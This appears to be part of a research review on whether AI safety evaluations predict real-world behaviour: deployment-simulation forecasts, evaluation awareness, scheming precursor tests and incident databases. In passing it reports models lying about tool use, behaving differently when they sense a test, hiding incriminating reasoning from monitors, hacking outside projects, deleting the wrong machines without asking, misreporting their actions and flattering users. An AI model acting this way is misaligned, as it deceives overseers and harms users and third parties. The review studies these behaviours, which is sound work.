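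The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the versions that reason before answering. The judge model, GPT-5 Thinking, checked the conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search.

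For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts publicly and did not look at the outcomes until the forecasts were final. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they simulated releases that had already happened. These simulations are weaker evidence, because people who know the outcomes can adjust a method until it matches them.

### Scoring a forecast of a rare event

Most of these behaviours are rare, so an error of 10 per 100,000 may be trivial for one and enormous for another. Williams and colleagues therefore usually describe errors as a factor:

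error factor = the larger of forecast / actual and actual / forecast

If the actual rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both wrong by a factor of 2. A forecast of zero would make the factor infinite, so the researchers calculate each rate as (K + ½) / (N + 1), where K is the number of cases in N replies. Zero cases in 100,000 replies then count as half a case.

Their formal tests use a different score, the negative log-likelihood:

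score = −(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) / N

Here p is the forecast rate, and K and N come from the real conversations. The score measures how surprising the outcome would be to someone who believed the forecast, so lower is better. A forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true rate.

This score gives common behaviours much more weight than rare ones. The forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, and the forecast for extremism by a factor of 3.5. But fabricated facts are about 70 times as common, so the smaller error affected the score about 40 times as much.

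The researchers compared the simulation's forecasts with two others. The first, the persistence forecast, assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one did. The second used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. To turn a model's failures on these prompts into a forecast, the researchers fitted a line for each behaviour through the results of three earlier models. A line fitted to three points is unreliable, so this forecast was not hard to beat. It also covered only nine of the 20 behaviours.

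### Predicting the direction of change

The simulation did best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Both methods covered nine behaviours across three releases, giving 27 cases. In 13 of these, the behaviour's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

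Three of the six large changes that the difficult prompts missed concerned extremism. Every model had passed all the extremism prompts, so the test was saturated and could not show any change. In real use, extremist replies rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Without the extremism cases, the simulation caught 9 of the remaining 10 changes and the difficult prompts caught 7, a much narrower lead. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the release with registered forecasts.

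Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across all 20 behaviours and three releases. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, and any method that identifies the common ones will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with actual rates, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

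### No overall gain over the last model's rates

The first registered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the persistence forecast, and the data did not support it. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
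| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would nearly disappear, but its rate tripled.

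The simulation scored better than the persistence forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Both had a median error factor of about 1.5 for GPT-5.4. With errors measured on a logarithmic scale, the published rates give the simulation a skill of only about 0.05 against persistence. Leaving out calculator hacking, its worst result, would raise that to 0.23. It isn't fair to drop the worst result after seeing the scores, but the difference shows how much one behaviour can affect the skill when there are only 20.

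The formal test was even more sensitive to single behaviours. If the fabricated facts category had been left out, the average would have favoured the simulation. That category is also one of the least reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, warns that removing personal details from conversations may cause the judge to flag fabrications that aren't there.

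Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was closer than persistence (a forecast of "no change") for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Large changes matter most to someone deciding on a release, but nobody knows in advance which behaviours will change, and picking them afterwards selects the cases in which persistence is bound to be wrong. A decision-maker sees only the forecasts, eight of which differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of those eight had the direction right.

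It helps to compare one simulation with another. The simulation forecast a harassment rate of 36.5, and when the researchers simulated GPT-5.2, they got 37.6. Comparing these two rates correctly suggests that little would change. Comparing the forecast with GPT-5.2's actual rate of 56.0 wrongly suggests a large fall, because the simulation undercounted harassment for both models.

The errors also tended to be in the dangerous direction, and the nine largest were all underestimates. Chan had warned that underestimating a risk may be worse than overestimating it, but also that a regulator who punishes only underestimates would encourage developers to exaggerate. Publishing the errors with their direction avoids that incentive and still lets readers see whether they tend to go one way.

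### What changed after registration

OpenAI registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before it released GPT-5.4. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team later found two mistakes. One had weakened the forecasts from difficult prompts. The other, a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, had made persistence look worse than it was.

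The table gives the p-value at each stage, which is the probability that luck alone would produce an average advantage at least as large as the simulation's:

| Forecasts | Against the last model's rates | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts made entirely before the release did not clearly beat either rival. The final p-value of 0.047 is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Readers can judge this themselves because the team registered its plans and published every version.

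### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people bring different requests to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate the two, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 a second time after its release, using conversations that people had really had with it:

actual / forecast = (actual / second simulation) × (second simulation / forecast)

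The first ratio on the right compares the same model on the same kind of requests, so any difference must come from the simulated conditions. In the second ratio, only the conversations differ.

Suppose a forecast is 10 per 100,000, the second simulation gives 12 and the actual rate is 36. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the unrealistic conditions for a factor of 3. If instead one error doubled the rate and the other halved it, they would cancel and the forecast would be right by luck.

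For GPT-5.4, unrealistic test conditions caused most of the largest errors. With perfectly realistic conditions, the worst error factor would have been about 2.5 instead of 21, so the conditions must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main fault was software that differed from what ChatGPT uses, and say they have since fixed it. This is encouraging because a developer can improve its own software but can't control what users will ask.

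The rates also drift while a model is in use. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more over the weeks of one model's deployment than between that model and the next. OpenAI changes its instructions to a model during that time, which may explain some of the drift. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have worked better.

### Behaviours too rare to see

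The third registered hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour above a rate of about 0.003%. An automated search of the 700,000 real conversations found none, which supported the hypothesis.

The researchers calculated the threshold by assuming that their search would notice any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.00286% should occur about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and has a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. Even with ten such behaviours, the most the researchers allowed for, the chance of missing at least one is below 5%.

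The assumption about noticing has had little testing. The researchers found that their search of a simulated release would have caught calculator hacking, which was new in GPT-5.1. But the behaviour was fairly common by then, and they already knew about it. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI tested a related ability with a monitor that grades coding agents' misbehaviour by severity. When OpenAI removed the description of one kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, the monitor still marked 95% of the severe cases as at least moderate. But it marked fewer than half as severe, and people mostly reviewed only the cases it marked severe.

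Finding no cases of a behaviour is weaker evidence when the sample is smaller. If the behaviour occurs at a rate p, the chance of seeing no cases in 100,000 replies is (1 − p)^100,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.00003. Zero cases therefore rule out rates above roughly 3 per 100,000 with 95% confidence, but they don't rule out lower rates. A rate of 3 per 100,000 would produce 30,000 cases in a billion replies. The limit doubles if the judge detects only half of the cases.

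If a test finds no failures, the highest failure rate that remains plausible is about 3 divided by the number of replies tested. To rule out a failure that happens once in ten million conversations, a developer would need to test about 30 million conversations. A sample of one million would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages, and recommends simulating deployment in addition to tests that try to provoke rare failures.

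Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then weighting the results to correct for this. If risky conversations are 1% of the total but half of the sample, each failure in them counts as one fiftieth of a failure. This only helps if people know which conversations are risky, and old conversations may not trigger failures that a new ability makes possible.

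### Models that recognise a test

Realistic conversations also make models less likely to realise that they are being tested. This realisation, called evaluation awareness, can spoil a test because a model may behave well only while it thinks it is being watched. Williams and colleagues checked GPT-5.2 for it in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model complete records and asked whether each came from a test. They searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks that this was a test of its alignment (whether it does what people intend). They also searched that reasoning for any thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it.

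| Source of the record | Classed as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Thinks about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (software repairs) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The first column exaggerates the problem a little. The copy often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, and a model can look as if it is taking an exam without behaving any differently. In real conversations, the false alarms mostly involved people who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The other two columns are more worrying because they concern the model's own reasoning during the task, though they miss any reasoning it didn't write down.

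The simulation is harder to make realistic for coding agents, which run commands, edit files and use the internet. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage that the simulation is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the responses to the agent's commands. This model can consult the original record, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only connections to outside services. OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 records of its employees' work. When the simulating model had all these aids, a judge that compared a real and a simulated record side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the aids, the figure was 11.6%.

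Newer models seem harder to fool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original records. Several models had produced those records, so part of the gap may come from differences between models rather than flaws in the simulation. But the judge also chose Astra's simulated record as the real one only 42.6% of the time. Some of the drop from the first study may be due to the use of a stronger judge.

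Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour in this simulation and Sol received 73. The difference was slightly larger among tasks in which neither model showed awareness, so awareness doesn't seem to explain it. But the monitor relies on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Astra's lower count could therefore be partly due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

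Evaluation awareness is much more common in artificial tests. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage and found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Because of Astra's rates, and because testing lasted only three days, Apollo concluded that the model's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way.

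Awareness of being tested could also make a model look worse than it is. UK AISI put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of the 499 runs where the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking outside software projects. It often considered that the setting might be simulated, and UK AISI doesn't yet know whether it would have done the same if it had believed the projects were real.

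### Forecasting from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use. The WildChat rates differed from the real ones by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for rates from recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

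In a companion study with five models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Forecasts this rough can separate common failures from rare ones, but they can't show that a new model is 30% safer than the last. When tested on WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 did engage in calculator hacking at close to the actual rate, although people wrote those conversations before the behaviour existed.

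The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours connected with longer tasks and tools, such as claiming to have finished work or to be working in the background. The average error for these was about 37 times that for the other behaviours. A few very large errors probably inflate that figure, since Sheahan and Carroll also report an average error factor of only 3.6 across all the forms of misalignment they tracked. Still, it makes sense that short chats from 2023 predict agents' behaviour poorly.

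Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning, which the judge uses to detect dishonesty. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error factor only from 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, since a confident answer looks the same from outside whether or not the model had doubts.

### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI now publishes forecasts of this kind when it releases a model. In the GPT-5.5 card, published in April 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 56 of every 100,000 replies would break its rules on harassment. It called the method experimental and warned of significant biases.

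In June OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) compared simulations of the new model and its predecessor. It forecast 40% more forbidden sexual content, roughly 40% fewer harmful replies about mental health, about 30% fewer false claims of finished work and 10% less concealed uncertainty. OpenAI selected these changes with a test that allows a 10% chance of a false alarm for each behaviour, and did not adjust for testing many behaviours at once. With 20 behaviours, chance alone could produce about two such changes.

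The same card should have reported how well the GPT-5.5 forecasts had done. OpenAI says it could not check them fairly because it had changed its simulation too much in between. The new card's harassment forecast was 8.6 per 100,000, less than a sixth of the earlier one, although OpenAI expected about the same amount of forbidden content overall from both models. Most of that drop probably comes from the change in measurement.

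This is the linking problem benchmark makers have when they replace a test. OpenAI could solve it by running the old and new versions of its method side by side for one release. Otherwise, each time it improves the method, it can no longer use the earlier results to judge whether the method works.

OpenAI checked the simulation's realism by replaying GPT-5.5's past conversations using the same model. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures don't include errors from changes in what users ask, so they aren't comparable with the errors of a real forecast.

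One forecast in the card was checked against real use. The simulation of coding work inside OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more severe unauthorised actions than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of employees' use found an increase of similar size. In one case, Sol could not find three virtual machines that a user had asked it to delete, so it wiped three others without asking.

### Early-warning tests that gave little warning

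Deployment simulation predicts a behaviour by looking for that same behaviour in similar conversations. Many safety tests have the harder aim of detecting a dangerous ability before it fully develops, by testing for its component abilities. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) checked whether two of Apollo's own sets of tests had done this.

By May 2024 Apollo had built tests of whether a model can reason about itself and keep track of what someone else knows, two abilities that scheming draws on. In December 2024 it published tests for scheming itself, in which a model discovers that its goal conflicts with what its developers want and may deceive them. Apollo later ran both sets on 22 models, 100 times per test, at three levels of difficulty, with fewer hints at the harder levels.

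To be a useful alarm, the early tests would need a threshold. For example, no model scoring below 0.3 on them would score above 0.1 on the scheming tests. Apollo tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each level. Most of the pairs that worked were almost trivial, and many others missed models that could scheme. The easy versions of the early tests had some predictive value, but the hard versions had none or were misleading.

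The hard versions failed partly because they depended on a single unusual insight. In one task, a model has to write an email containing a certain word, but a filter garbles that word in everything the model writes. The easy version explains the filter and names the file that controls it. The hard version gives no hint, and even very capable models often scored zero because they never checked whether something was changing their words. A zero for that reason doesn't show that a model is unable to scheme.

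Scores on the early tests correlated with general ability at 0.82, compared with 0.41 for the scheming tests. The early tests seem to have measured mostly how capable a model was, while the scheming tests also depended on what it was inclined to do. Apollo thinks its scheming tests mix capability and inclination, which makes them an imperfect target for any prediction.

Apollo presents this as a research note, less rigorous than a paper, and it covers only one organisation's tests. Apollo also compared one set of tests with another, as Chan had proposed, so even a good result would not have shown that the tests predict behaviour after release. But companies' safety policies rely on early warnings of this kind, and Apollo judged the reliability it found clearly insufficient for such high stakes. It recommends testing directly for the dangerous ability wherever possible.

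### Who measures the outcome

Predictive validity has to be checked against an outcome measured separately from the test, and OpenAI's study only partly does this. The later conversations are new, but the same judge model labels the replies before and after release. If the judge misses half of all harassment, a forecast of 20 per 100,000 will match a measured rate of 20 even though the true rate is 40. The judge also belongs to the same family as the models it grades and may share their blind spots. Human graders could check for such errors by labelling a random sample of real replies without seeing the judge's labels.

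OpenAI also controls the conversations, the judge and the decision to publish. Outsiders can repeat the WildChat simulations, but they can't compare the results with ChatGPT's real rates. Other developers could run the whole study on their own users' conversations, and Williams and colleagues encourage them to test how well public data predict their models' behaviour. Until several have run it, nobody can tell how much of the method's success depends on ChatGPT's users or on the small differences between one GPT-5 model and the next. The method may do worse when a release gives users something new, because old conversations can't contain requests that nobody had thought of making.

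The main study also left out business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and the API through which other companies build products on the models. It excluded users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data, and someone planning a serious crime might well be among them. Evaluators therefore have to learn about rare and severe harm from incident reports and from tests designed to provoke it.

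## Whether evaluations can be checked against real incidents

People test AI models partly to prevent harm, so one way to judge the tests is to compare their results with the harm that later occurs. An evaluator could check whether a test before release had pointed to each reported incident, and whether harm followed each test that a model failed. Incidents are a more independent check than some others because test makers have little control over them. Lawsuits and news reports don't depend on a judge model, whereas in OpenAI's deployment simulations one judge model labelled both the forecasts and the outcomes. But incident records are incomplete, and nobody knows by how much. Developers also fix or hold back many of the models that fail their tests, so the failures that tests catch seldom become incidents.

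### What the databases contain

The best-known record is the AI Incident Database, a public collection that opened in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event in which an AI system played an important part in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They don't try to establish whether every allegation is true.

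These rules exclude much of what evaluations measure. A chatbot's wrong answer usually doesn't count as an incident if nobody relies on it. An event counts as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, it is a near miss if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. A model can therefore do badly on a test of factual accuracy and still have a clean incident record, even if the test and the record are both correct.

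Stanford HAI takes its yearly incident counts from this database. The counts stayed below 100 until 2022, then reached 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a separate monitor that automatically collects incidents from news in many languages. It counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

Such totals can shrink a great deal when someone reads the entries. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users. The OECD monitor had 77 matches for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained.

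The AI Incident Database had 12 matches for the same year. Six were individual cases, three combined many events into one story, and three reported safety tests in which chatbots had given dangerous answers. Anyone who used all 12 to check whether safety tests predict harm would be counting some test results as real incidents.

### Why the counts don't measure risk

The number of reported incidents is the product of three quantities:

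reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm reported

The number of reported incidents rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. Assuming the share of incidents reported stayed the same, harm per use fell by 22% if AI use doubled, but rose by 29% if use grew by only 20%. The count alone therefore can't show whether AI became safer.

Aviation has the denominator that AI lacks. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. AI companies rarely publish comparable figures on use, so Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate them for their self-harm example. They started from the number of people who use ChatGPT each week, its share of web traffic to AI chatbots and the share of its users who are in the United States. They combined these with OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning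 or intent:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which Americans sought support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, chatbots did more harm in total but less per conversation. The fall in the bottom row comes from OpenAI's own evaluations of its models on difficult conversations about self-harm. The researchers applied the results to all such conversations and to other companies' chatbots. The estimate is a reasonable attempt to describe the trend, but it can't be used to check those evaluations, because it assumes they are right.

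The share of harm that gets reported is even harder to estimate. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that journalists favour surprising or controversial events, that people submit only a very small fraction of the reported incidents to the database, and that nearly all the submissions are in English. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the incidents, so the count could fall if one of them submitted less.

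The uneven coverage also makes companies hard to compare. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, linked OpenAI to more of them than to any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet. The study warns that databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI's total may mostly reflect how many people use ChatGPT and how many journalists write about it.

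The database and the media can also amplify each other. In early 2026 the database's editors wrote in a blog post that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian reported that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale, and described the post as a study. Coverage like this is likely to lead to more submissions.

### What happened when researchers checked the database

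Epidemiologists have similar trouble with disease, since many sick people never see a doctor and reports arrive late. They correct for the delays, compare cases with the number of people at risk, and decide which phase an outbreak is in, even when they can't tell how many people are ill. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, tried this approach on AI incidents. They defined six phases:

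1. No known incidents
2. Rare incidents
3. Rapid growth without effective controls
4. Common harm without effective controls
5. Common harm that controls have reduced
6. Rare harm under effective controls

The researchers could check the results for self-driving cars because California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and its total mileage each year. They assigned a phase to each month from January 2019 to February 2025, first using the AI Incident Database and then the state's collision reports. The two sources gave the same phase in only 15.3% of months.

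To find out how much of that agreement was luck, they used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Bean and colleagues' version of kappa assumed that a guesser picks every answer equally often. Cohen's version works out chance agreement from how often each source actually uses each label. If two sources each label 90% of months "quiet" and the rest "busy", they will agree on 82% of months by luck alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and agreement of 82% gives a kappa of 0. For the self-driving data, chance agreement was 9.7%:

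κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The monthly numbers of incidents in the database and collisions in the state's records had a correlation of only 0.123. Perfect agreement would give 1, so the database showed almost nothing about when collisions in the state's records rose and fell. Reports reached the database an average of 170 days late, but this was not the main reason for the weak correlation, because shifting one series by up to six months raised it only to 0.199.

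Some of the disagreement was inevitable. The study counts 85 months (although its dates span 74), and the database had no incidents in 46 of them. The study put those 46 months in the first phase, where the state's data could never match them because California had at least one collision every month. The sources agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, compared with about 8 expected by chance.

The two sources also record different kinds of event. California's reports include minor collisions, up to 22 a month, while the database never had more than four incidents a month and seems to include some crashes in other states. The low kappa therefore doesn't show that the database misses serious crashes, only that its monthly counts are a poor guide to how often accidents happen, even for cars, whose accidents are much easier to notice than a chatbot's bad advice.

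Abraham and colleagues had more success reading the reports than counting them. From the reports alone, they identified Waymo's arrival on California's roads, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. They take this as evidence that experts can learn things from the database that statistics miss. That is plausible, but they had the state's data and presumably already knew the history. A fair test would use experts unfamiliar with both.

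McGregor, who co-founded the effort behind the database, also co-wrote the study. He deserves credit for helping publish such strong evidence against taking the database's counts at face value.

### Failures that never reach the record

Even a complete record of incidents would have a gap, because a model that nobody releases can't harm the public. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the company cancelled the release in September after tests found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then misreport what it had done. OpenAI confirmed the decision, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Because the model wasn't released, no incident database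 will show whether the tests prevented harm or were wrong.

Suppose that developers prepare 100 models and hold back every one that fails a safety test:

| | Would cause serious harm | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the test, held back | 15 | 5 |
| Passes the test, released | 4 | 76 |

The test catches 15 of the 19 harmful models, which is quite good. But the incident record contains only the four that passed, so the test appears to have missed every harmful model. A better test that caught 18 of the 19 would look just as bad, because the only model in the record would still be one that passed.

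Selection also weakens the correlation between test scores and harm. Statisticians call this range restriction, and when people select on the test score itself, its effect is:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among all the models, r′ is the correlation among the released ones, and u is the standard deviation of the released models' scores divided by that of all the models' scores. If r is 0.6 and the released models' scores vary half as much (u = 0.5), r′ is 0.3 / √0.73, or about 0.35. The test is as good as before, but the correlation is lower because the released models' scores are more similar.

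### How hiring researchers corrected too much

Psychologists who study hiring have dealt with this for decades. Employers hire the applicants with the best scores and never see how the others would have done the job, so a useful test can look weak. Researchers therefore run the formula backwards to estimate the correlation among all applicants:

r = (r′/u) / √(1 − r′² + r′²/u²)

The corrected correlation depends heavily on u. An observed correlation of 0.35 is corrected to 0.60 if u = 0.5, but only to 0.38 if u = 0.9.

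In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues reviewed the main summaries of this research and concluded that many had corrected too much. A large share of the studies had tested people already in the job who had not been hired using that test. Their scores usually varied almost as much as those of applicants, so u should have been close to 1. But the summaries had often applied a much smaller u, taken from other studies, to all of them. Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimated validity of most hiring methods by 0.10 to 0.20. The estimate for tests of general mental ability fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and structured interviews had the highest estimate, at 0.42. Other psychologists have since argued that some of these studies need a larger correction.

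AI evaluators could easily make the same mistake. A developer whose safety test correlates with later harm at 0.2 could claim a true correlation of 0.63 by assuming u is 0.25. Outsiders can't check such a claim unless they know how the unreleased models scored.

The formula for correcting range restriction also assumes that selection leaves the models unchanged, which is often false. Unlike an employer who rejects an applicant, a developer can retrain a failing model until it passes. The model may then be safer, or it may only have become better at passing the test. The formula can't distinguish between these two cases.

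### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

For at least one incident, the developer has described what its tests showed beforehand. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. Users complained within days, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. On 2 May it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which explained what had gone wrong.

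Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the favourable results despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

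The user trial was a weak safeguard because it measured much the same thing that had caused the problem. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought this had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. People often like answers that agree with them, so a model that learns to flatter users from such training will tend to do well in a trial that measures whether users like it.

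OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when it could not measure them well and other metrics looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and add sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

Some evidence suggests that the new evaluations tracked sycophancy in real use. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that the model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a fixed set of conversations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, a fall of 64%. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. These results are close, but OpenAI made both measurements and may have used similar graders. It had also used a sycophancy score as a training signal, so the model might have learned to satisfy the grader.

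This case shows that an evaluation can miss a problem that people notice quickly. It doesn't show that evaluators should always trust testers' unease, because nobody has published how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. The case might not appear in a count of incidents, because under the AI Incident Database's rules, flattery would probably count only if it led to harm.

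### Deciding whether a test predicted an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Whether any published evaluation had warned of this depends on how closely a test must match the incident. If finding strong hacking skills is enough, every earlier test that found them was a warning. A stricter standard would require a test that showed agents leaving their test environment to attack a real organisation. UK AISI's exercise in which GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software projects comes close, but OpenAI's report of it appeared in September, after the break-in.

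*Whose Risks Count?* had a similar problem when it compared incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors. It counted an incident as covered if a company had disclosed that type of risk, but acknowledged that a stricter comparison of the texts would have found fewer matches. Evaluators could avoid arguing about what counts as a match after each incident by writing down in advance what kind of event each test warns of and how soon it might happen. They would also have to count the warnings that no incident followed. With hundreds of safety tests available, someone can probably find one that seems to have predicted almost any incident.

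### Who has to report incidents

Better records depend partly on the law. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list China, the European Union, California and South Korea as the only jurisdictions that had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025. Mengesha and colleagues describe the rules as of May 2026 but leave out China and South Korea. Together, the two papers give these details:

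| Law | Who reports | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and organisations that use the systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents, to the EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control |
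| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Similar events |
| China's rules on generative AI | Service providers | Illegal content |

A law can exist before its duties apply. When Wei and Heim wrote, the EU's rules for high-risk systems were still awaiting implementation.

These laws will help regulators investigate individual cases, but they won't produce a public record like California's for self-driving cars. The EU does not require authorities to combine or publish the reports, and the American laws do not require public disclosure either. The thresholds for reporting are also high. The GPT-4o update would probably not have been reportable under SB 53 if the law had existed then, because it caused no catastrophe, breach or loss of control.

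### What a usable record would need

Evaluators can work with incomplete incident reports, but they need to know roughly what share of incidents they hear about. The longer version of Wei and Heim's paper cites a study that estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the US are reported. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed, so researchers could compare them and find collisions missing from each.

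Mandatory reporting can discourage candour if people expect punishment. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, notes that the records that help a company improve its product can also expose it to liability. Aviation partly solves this problem by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect voluntary safety reports and keep the reporters anonymous. Wei and Heim think that learning from incidents and holding companies accountable may require separate systems, because few systems do both well.

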